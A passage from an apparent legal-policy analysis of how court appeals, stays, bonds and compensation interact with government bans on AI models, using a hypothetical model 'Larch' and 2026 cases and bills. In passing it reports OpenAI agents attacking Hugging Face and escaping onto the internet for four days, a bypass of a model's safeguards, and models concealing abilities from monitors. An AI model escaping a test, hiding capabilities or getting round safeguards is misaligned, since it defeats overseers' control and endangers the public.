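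If Larch's regulator lost in the first court and then chose to lift its ban, the developer would have a good argument for keeping the ruling in place. The Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994) that a losing party who settles the case should not normally get the ruling vacated. A ban with a fixed end date avoids that problem for the regulator, since the case becomes moot without the regulator making any new decision.

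### Withdrawing a ban and issuing another

A regulator can quickly replace an order that a judge has blocked, as the US Department of the Interior did with its six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. The department imposed the moratorium on 28 May 2010. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued along with other companies. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium because the department had not adequately explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others.

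The government asked the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the Gulf states, for a stay, which it refused on 8 July. Four days later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one, to last until 30 November, with a longer explanation and nearly the same effect. The government then argued that the original case was moot. Feldman rejected that argument on 1 September because he thought the second moratorium was substantially the same as the first. Later that month the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal against his injunction as moot. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, before any appeals court had ruled on whether either version was lawful.

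Feldman held the department in contempt for undermining his injunction. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling in November 2012 by two votes to one, because his injunction had blocked the first moratorium but had not forbidden a new one. Hornbeck had won the injunction within a month, yet the rigs stayed idle for most of the period the department had originally planned.

Salazar's second order may have been legitimate. Feldman had faulted the department's reasoning, and a regulator that gives better reasons is doing what the court asked. Oil from the blown-out well was also still flowing into the Gulf when Salazar issued the order. But given Hornbeck's experience, Larch's developer should ask for an injunction that covers any new order resting on the same evidence. A judge might refuse, because it is hard to rule on reasons the regulator hasn't given yet.

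### The EU rule on continuing interest

In the EU courts, an applicant must keep an interest in the case until the judgment, which means it must still stand to gain from having the decision annulled. If that interest disappears, the court declares that it no longer needs to rule. This resembles American mootness, but EU applicants can more easily keep a case going after officials lift a measure.

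In *Abdulrahim v Council and Commission* (2013), a man challenged his inclusion on an EU list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the EU removed him from it while the case was under way. The General Court held there was nothing left to decide. The Court of Justice disagreed, because a ruling that the listing was unlawful could help restore his reputation. An AI developer could make a similar argument if the Commission had publicly called its model a danger to hospitals.

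An applicant can also rely on the risk of repetition. In *Commission v Wunenburger* (2007), an official who had failed to get a senior Commission post could continue his challenge because the Commission might use the same flawed selection procedure again. The alleged error must be one that could recur regardless of the facts of the case. For Larch's developer, that again favours arguments about the Commission's powers over arguments about one set of tests.

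The EU and the United States also differ on compensation. A company can sue the EU institutions for damages, and a ruling that the ban was unlawful would help its claim. Artegodan, a maker of slimming drugs, won such a ruling but received no damages. Even so, the possibility of a claim gives a court a reason to decide a case after the ban has ended. The US federal government is immune from damages, so US courts lack that reason.

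### Appeals and release cycles compared

The median federal appeal in the United States has taken roughly nine or ten months from filing to decision in recent years, according to the federal judiciary's statistics. Changji Esquel's appeal ended about eight and a half months after the lower court refused its injunction. FedEx sued over export controls in 2019 and lost in the D.C. Circuit in July 2022, according to Trade Law Daily's *FedEx Loses Appeal in Lawsuit Against BIS* (2022). In the EU, the General Court took an average of about 18 months to close a case in 2023, and an appeal to the Court of Justice can add a year or more.

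AI companies work much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.6 eleven months later, on 9 July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, then Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by 9 June. It released Claude Sonnet 5 on the day Lutnick lifted the controls.

AI companies generally keep a model available after releasing a newer one. Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus for about 22 months and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about 16, but OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers less than five months after launch.

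| | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days |
| Average gap between Anthropic's top models, February to June 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Average gap between OpenAI's versions, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's expedited case in the D.C. Circuit | 6½ months |
| Median US appeal | 9 to 10 months |
| Availability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 months |
| Average General Court case | 18 months |

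An average American appeal therefore lasts longer than the release windows of four or five successive models combined. Even the 60-day limit for emergency aviation appeals, the fastest full appeal among the systems compared earlier, is slightly longer than the average gap between OpenAI's versions. The EU's General Court moved quickly in 2022 when it ruled on the EU's ban on the Russian broadcaster RT France in under five months, but that would still be too slow for a model with a two-month release window.

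The problem is somewhat smaller than these gaps suggest. Some new versions are minor improvements, and many customers keep using an older model because they have tested their products with it. But revenue probably falls once a better model is available, so an early ban costs more than the steady rates used for Larch so far would imply. Suppose Larch would earn $150 million of its $200 million in its first eight weeks. A 60-day ban from launch would then cost just over $150 million, instead of $44 million.

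The danger can also shrink during the appeal. If an open-weight model with the same abilities appears in June, keeping Larch offline until December protects almost nobody. A court that reviews only the evidence from March could uphold a ban that no longer serves its purpose.

### How each side can use delay

If the ban stays in force during the appeal, delay helps the regulator. Larch is worth less to its developer each week, so the developer will accept conditions in April that it would have rejected if it could have waited for a ruling. The regulator can also lift the ban shortly before a hearing it expects to lose, then use the same disputed power against the next model.

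If a court suspends the ban, the developer gains from delay. It can ask for extra time to file its briefs, demand more documents and keep selling Larch until customers no longer want it. By the time the regulator wins, the developer may have retired the model or released a slightly changed version under another name. Lutnick restricted two named models, so an order worded the same way might not cover "Larch 1.1". The regulator would then have to issue a new order and defend it from the beginning, the reverse of the problem in Hornbeck.

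An appeal can outlast the release window even when everyone acts in good faith. Lawyers often need a few more weeks to prepare a technical case, and two ordinary extensions may use up the whole window.

### Whether a negotiated fix is better than a ruling

Since a ruling usually comes too late, a quick agreement may serve everyone better. The Fable 5 negotiations produced a filter against the known bypass, and customers got the model back within three weeks. An injunction could have let Fable 5 return with the bypass still open, and if Anthropic had lost in court, defenders of computer systems would have gone without the model for much longer. Officials and engineers could also discuss technical details that a judge would have struggled to follow, and change the filter as they learned more.

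The agreement's value depends on facts that outsiders cannot check. If Sacks was right about the bypass, the government removed a serious risk in 18 days. If Anthropic was right, the new filter mainly blocked more harmless requests, and the company gave the government early access to future models to end an unjustified ban.

Anthropic was also negotiating under pressure. It had recently filed to go public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at any time. A company in that position may agree to things that no court would order. The agreement may still be good for the public, since early testing could well catch dangerous abilities before release. But neither customers such as Legion nor the people a cyberattack might harm took part in the talks.

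Other developers learned little about what would get their own models banned. The four members of Congress had asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models had the same ability and what standard a developer must meet to end a ban. A court ruling might have answered some of these questions, even if it came too late for Fable 5. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI objected to the arrangement but had no ruling on the government's powers to cite in its negotiations.

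## Partial access, compensation and faster appeals

OpenAI and the government chose a middle course between a full release and a full ban when they limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers. A judge could do something similar with Larch by letting the model run on conditions during the appeal, making one side cover the other's losses, or speeding up the case so that a wrong guess in March would do less damage.

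### Conditions on a model that stays online

| Condition | Who would order it | How to check it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted users only | Court or regulator | Compare the customer list with server records | Customers share accounts, or thieves steal them |
| Disabled functions | Regulator, or a court if the function is easy to separate | Laboratory tests | Users split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps |
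| Stronger filters | Regulator | Laboratory attempts to get around them | New bypasses appear, and harmless requests fail |
| Logging | Court or regulator | Inspect samples of the logs | Officials may find misuse only after the damage |
| Usage limits | Court or regulator | Server records | An attacker opens many accounts |
| No open-weight release | Court or regulator | Security audits and searches of download sites | Somebody steals or leaks the weights |

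Vetting customers works best if the regulator's main worry is anonymous misuse. The hospital could keep reading scans with Larch, and if someone misused its account, the developer would know whose account it was. But somebody has to choose the approved customers, and officials with that power could favour large companies or exclude their own critics. A judge could reduce that risk by setting the criteria herself and having an independent firm apply them.

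A function is easy to disable if it is a separate tool, such as Larch's ability to run programs on the internet. Larch's knowledge of software flaws is much harder to remove, because the model uses the same knowledge to repair code.

Logging produces evidence, though it does little to stop a determined attacker. After two months of logged access, the judge would know how many people had asked Larch for help with an attack and how often it had complied. She could not learn this under a complete ban. But logging also reduces users' privacy. In May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

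A hold on open weights is the easiest condition to justify, because publication is the only step the court could not reverse. The developer would keep most of its revenue if Larch stayed available through its servers. The hold would still hurt a hospital that cannot legally send scans to an outside server, and a company whose whole business is publishing weights would get almost nothing from the compromise. Mark and Scher classify a limit on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which courts would probably allow if it had proper procedural safeguards.

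Someone also has to check that the developer is complying. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the US government in 2002, the court's order set up a committee of three software experts who could inspect the company's source code and interview its staff. The committee worked until 2011. A similar panel could check Larch's filters and logs, but it would have to start within days to be useful during a nine-month appeal.

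### When a court can write the terms

Section 705 lets a court postpone an agency's action "on such conditions as may be required". A judge could therefore suspend the ban on Larch for as long as the developer served only vetted customers. The developer would be free to refuse these terms, but the ban would then stay in place.

The Supreme Court adopted a compromise of this kind in June 2017, when it let President Trump's travel ban take effect except for people with a genuine connection to a person or organisation in the United States. Justice Clarence Thomas predicted a flood of litigation. Within three days the government decided that grandparents did not count as close family. Two weeks later a judge in Hawaii ruled that they did, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place on 19 July. If a judge limited Larch to "security researchers", the parties would probably be back in court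 just as quickly over who qualified.

Judges have less freedom to set conditions on technical operations. In the *Winter* litigation, a district judge ordered the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court removed that condition, largely because naval officers said it would disrupt training. A judge who specified how often Larch's filter could fail would face the same objection.

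A judge also has to leave room for the regulator to design its own compromise. In 2007 a judge stopped farmers from planting any more of the alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive weedkiller until the Department of Agriculture had studied whether its genes would spread to other crops. The department proposed allowing planting under conditions, such as minimum distances from ordinary alfalfa, but the judge barred even limited planting. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that he should have let the department decide first, and that opponents could then challenge its decision.

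A judge is therefore safest choosing a restriction that one side has proposed and that someone can verify without a technical dispute, such as a customer list or a hold on weights. For filters, she could give the regulator two weeks either to say what standard a filter must meet or to explain why no filter would be good enough.

### Why a bond is not enough

Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may grant a preliminary injunction only if the applicant provides security, usually a bond. If the injunction turns out to be wrong, the bond pays the restrained party's losses. This works fairly well between two companies, because a company wrongly stopped from selling a product for six months can usually calculate its lost profit.

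Rule 65(c) covers security for injunctions, while Rule 18 lets an appeals court require security when it stays an agency's order. Judges have wide discretion over the amount, and Judge Lin set Anthropic's bond at only $100. In March 2025 the White House told agencies to ask for security whenever someone sought an injunction against the government. The bond amount normally limits what a party harmed by a mistaken injunction can recover. The Supreme Court noted in *W.R. Grace v. Rubber Workers* (1983) that without a bond, that party has no claim for damages.

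In Larch's case, the bond would cover losses to the regulator, the party the injunction restrains, but most of the damage from an attack on a power grid would fall on households and businesses outside the case. They would have to sue the developer separately and prove that Larch had contributed to the attack.

The size of the bond is also a problem. A large developer could post a bond for $250 million, the expected damage in the earlier example. But if the attack happened, it would cost $50 billion, and the bond would cover half a cent of each dollar lost. If the judge demanded the full $50 billion, hardly any company could pay, so the bond would amount to a ban. No bond could compensate people who died because a hospital lost power.

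Money is more useful for enforcing conditions. A judge could require the developer to deposit $50 million and forfeit part of it for each week in which it served customers who had not passed the vetting. That would give the developer a reason to check accounts carefully, though a company that expected to earn much more by cheating could simply accept the penalty.

### Compensation for a wrongful ban

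The US government does not have to provide security under Rule 65(c). If a court stopped Larch at the regulator's request and the developer later won, the developer would have no bond from which to recover its losses.

The developer could try to sue for negligence, but the Federal Tort Claims Act, which permits many such suits against the government, excludes those over officials' policy judgements. In March 1989 the Food and Drug Administration reported cyanide in two Chilean grapes, after an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Santiago that he had poisoned fruit. The agency blocked Chilean fruit for several days. Growers and importers claimed that its laboratory had mishandled the tests. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that they could not sue, because the decision to block the fruit was a policy judgement even if it rested on bad laboratory work. A developer who thought the regulator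 had tested Larch incompetently would face the same defence.

The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts seldom apply this rule to safety measures or temporary restrictions. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Payment is also generally available only if officials were acting within their authority, so a developer that proved the regulator had no power over AI models could weaken its own claim. European law allows damages claims against the EU institutions, but Artegodan received nothing even though it had won its case.

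Legislators can choose to compensate companies for losses from a ban. In April 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned children's pyjamas treated with Tris, a flame retardant that tests had linked to cancer. Manufacturers had used it to meet the government's fire-safety rules. The danger was probably real, but a federal judge soon found the ban unlawful because the agency had skipped required procedures. President Carter vetoed a compensation bill in 1978, and companies did not get the right to claim their losses until the end of 1982.

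Guaranteed compensation would make it easier for a judge to leave a ban in force during an appeal. If the developer knew it would receive $200 million after winning, its loss would no longer be irreparable, and the judge could concentrate on the danger of deployment. If there were a 40% chance that the ban was unlawful, the expected cost to taxpayers would be $80 million.

But guaranteed compensation might lead the regulator to avoid necessary bans because of the cost. Until 1988, American law required the Environmental Protection Agency to compensate owners of pesticides it had suspended and then cancelled. Congress ended most of these payments to manufacturers, partly because the expense discouraged the agency from acting. A general guarantee would also pay developers of dangerous models whenever officials made a procedural mistake, as with Tris. A narrower scheme could pay only if the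 court found that the model did not pose the risk the regulator had alleged. Judges often decide such cases without ruling on the risk, so Congress would have to create a separate hearing for it.

### The TikTok case

Faster judgments reduce the need for both bonds and compensation. In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the video app's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that supported TikTok could be fined $5,000 for each American user. Congress sent all challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. It also allowed the president to extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well advanced.

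TikTok sued on 7 May 2024 but did not need interim relief at first, because the ban was still months away. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law 213 days later, on 6 December. TikTok then asked for an injunction while it took the case to the Supreme Court, estimating that it would lose about a third of its daily American users in a one-month shutdown. The judges refused on 13 December, noting that TikTok had not identified any case in which a court had upheld an act of Congress and then blocked it during a further appeal.

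The Supreme Court did not rule on the injunction before hearing the case itself. On 18 December it scheduled argument for 10 January, and on 17 January it unanimously upheld the law, two days before the deadline. The dispute took 255 days, including about a month at the Supreme Court.

That speed had drawbacks. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote that, with only a few days after the argument, he was less certain than he would have liked. The justices also declined to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not seen. They could decide the case without it because Congress had explained its concerns publicly, but in a dispute over a secret test of Larch, the classified evidence might be most of the regulator's case.

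TikTok had also offered conditions instead of a sale. Under a draft agreement, the American software company Oracle would have inspected TikTok's source code, and the government could have shut the app down if TikTok broke the terms. Officials rejected the offer because they did not believe anyone could verify compliance. A Justice Department official told the D.C. Circuit that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected to take three years to review it. The court deferred to the officials' judgement. A developer who proposes conditions for Larch should therefore offer ones that an outsider can check in days.

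TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January, after the Supreme Court upheld the law. It returned the next day, when Trump, who was about to take office, had promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, without making the certification that the statute required for an extension. TikTok stayed online for about a year while he extended the pause four times, until a joint venture with majority American ownership took over the US business in January 2026.

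A promise not to enforce a ban protects a company less reliably than a stay. Apple and Google restored TikTok to their app stores only on 13 February 2025, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be liable. Larch's developer could have similar trouble with its cloud suppliers. Such a promise also poses a danger to the public, because people outside the government may have no easy way to challenge it in court.

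Congress could delay the TikTok ban for nine months because it was worried about data collection and propaganda, harms that build up gradually. A similar delay could work if a regulator were concerned about an AI model's effects on, say, teenagers' mental health. It would be a poor choice for a model that might help someone attack a hospital within a week.

### Expiry dates and expert reviewers

For urgent dangers, a legislature can let the ban start immediately but make it expire. A federal temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side already has such a limit. It ends after 14 days unless the judge extends it once for the same period or the other side agrees to a longer extension. A 30-day limit on the Larch ban would cut the cost of a wrongful order from $200 million to about $22 million.

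If a ban expired after 30 days unless renewed, the regulator would have to act to keep it, instead of the developer having to act to lift it. But a real danger might last longer than 30 days, and officials might miss the deadline. If they were a day late, they could still stop a hosted model again, but a new order would come too late if the developer of an open-weight model had already published the weights. An expiry clause should therefore restore only hosted access and keep open-weight release on hold until a court rules.

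Deadlines for courts are hard to enforce. A deadline has little force if nothing happens when judges miss it, but if the ban ends whenever they are late, a dangerous model may return to use because of a delay unrelated to its safety, such as a clerk's illness.

Specialist reviewers can make short deadlines easier to meet, as in aviation appeals, and they could also handle secret evidence. Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission has heard deportation cases involving national security since the late 1990s. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see the secret evidence and argue for the person facing deportation, but generally cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this is fair only if the person knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

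For Larch, a cleared engineer could join the lawyer and check whether the regulator had tested the model with its normal filters. Such an engineer might be hard to find, because many people with the right skills have worked for the developer or a rival.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, "but such petition does not stay such order". The secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

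If Larch's developer received an order on 1 March, it would have to ask for reconsideration by 3 March and would get an answer by 8 March. Unlike in an emergency aviation case, that quick answer would come from the official who issued the order. The developer could go to court until 30 April. The bill has no provision on court stays, so the usual four-factor test would presumably apply. It also sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no expiry date for the order.

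The secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, so it could cut off particular users or uses and leave the rest of the service running. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users how the order affected them and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance through audits, inspections or data from the company's systems. Breaking an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for Larch's developer, which earns about $740,000 a day from the model, but it is about 15% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year.

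The power is narrower than the bill's title suggests. The secretary can act only after a "covered incident", such as a model causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct, or concealing its abilities from a monitoring system. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so a laboratory test showing that Larch could break into a power company's network would not be enough. The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million in annual revenue from such models and offer them through a hosted service or something similar. Larch's developer, at about $267 million a year, would fall below that threshold unless its other models made up the difference. A company that only published open weights might not be covered.

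CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that the testing exemption excludes the incidents that prompted the bill, such as OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Officials could reply that the agents had left the test once they reached the open internet, but a court would have to decide. The article's larger objection is that attackers could exploit a mandatory shutdown mechanism, as researchers found was possible with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the government built-in access. The comparison is imperfect, since companies that run hosted models can already switch them off. But letting more officials and suppliers trigger a shutdown would give attackers more people to impersonate.

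### Other proposals

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an independent agency with several possible responses. A narrow way around a model's safeguards might require only a patch and monitoring. A more serious risk could lead to restricted access and extra logging, and only an acute national-security threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would first spend up to 72 hours checking the claimed risk. It could then restrict the model temporarily, but the order would lapse after 30 days without independent validation and a written decision.

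The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* proposes dividing the work between existing bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only if the centre had issued a written finding. Officials could suspend public access only with a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which they would have to send to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

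The word "ongoing" could prevent the government from acting before a first attack. The renewal rule is also too strict if the original evidence is still sound. If a reliable test in March showed that Larch could attack a power grid, and the developer had changed nothing by April, the regulator should not need a different test to keep the ban.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that offers legislators a choice of safeguards. In one version, the agency would have to sue before restricting a model. For imminent catastrophic risks, it could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic does not specify the length of that period. Of the four proposals in the table, only this one deals directly with what happens while a court considers the case.

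| | Who decides | Evidence needed | Default during an appeal | Time limit | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Reconsideration does not suspend the order; no provision on court stays | None for the order | None stated |
| Rasser | New independent agency | Independently validated finding | No provision on stays | 30 days for a written decision | Validated fix, or the order lapses |
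| Atlantic Council | Commerce Department, on the centre's finding | Broad, ongoing harm | No provision on stays | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | Published appeal process, or expiry |
| Anthropic | Court, or agency first in an emergency | Specified violations, including an evaluator's finding of significant risk | Emergency restriction ends unless a court upholds it in time | Not specified | Correct the violation |

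A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was more restrictive. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Larch could cause $50 billion in damage, far above that threshold, but a judge might well decide that a 0.5% chance over nine months is not an imminent threat. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after such criticism.

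*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines broader legislation based on risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside AI companies and limits on the pace of development. Michael Parekh explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that the government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A capable agency would stop models that reached certain abilities without matching safeguards.

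Under such a law, a stay could let training continue if developers were free to train until the agency objected, but not if they needed approval first, as in *Moccia*.

Perez concentrates on making a stop effective and well evidenced. He proposes emergency powers over the infrastructure that AI agents run on, so that officials could order a cloud company to cut an agent off if its developer could not. He would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a stop, which would also help judges in disputes like the one over Fable 5. He also wants fallback systems that do not depend on AI, which would reduce the harm from a ban or an accident. For example, a hospital with a working alternative to Larch has less to lose while the court decides.

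### Regulatory capture and delay

Critics of these proposals worry that AI companies will end up controlling the body that is supposed to restrain them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was already ahead commercially when he called for a slowdown. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. An established developer could benefit from vetting rules and mandatory evaluations that a start-up could not afford. It could also use the process against a rival by reporting a flaw in the rival's model just before launch.

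Rasser replies that this had in effect already happened in June, when Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings on Fable 5 directly to a cabinet secretary. He argues that an agency with published findings, conflict-of-interest rules and government funding would at least leave a record that others could challenge. His argument about secrecy is persuasive, but a formal agency could still depend on companies for expertise and future staff.

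Others fear that this procedure would take too long. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for four days. A regulator that had to conduct a 72-hour review before restricting them would have lost most of that time. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. When an attack is already under way, the regulator needs power to act first and face review afterwards, as the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's emergency option would allow. A three-day review would usually be worth the delay if researchers had found the flaw in a laboratory.

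Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would only check a specific claim against tests it had already run. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he would build the agency around, had about 30 staff in July 2026 and had received roughly $30 million since 2024. If it had to investigate several models at once, it could easily miss the 30-day deadline. Under his proposal, the restrictions would then lapse whether or not the models were safe.
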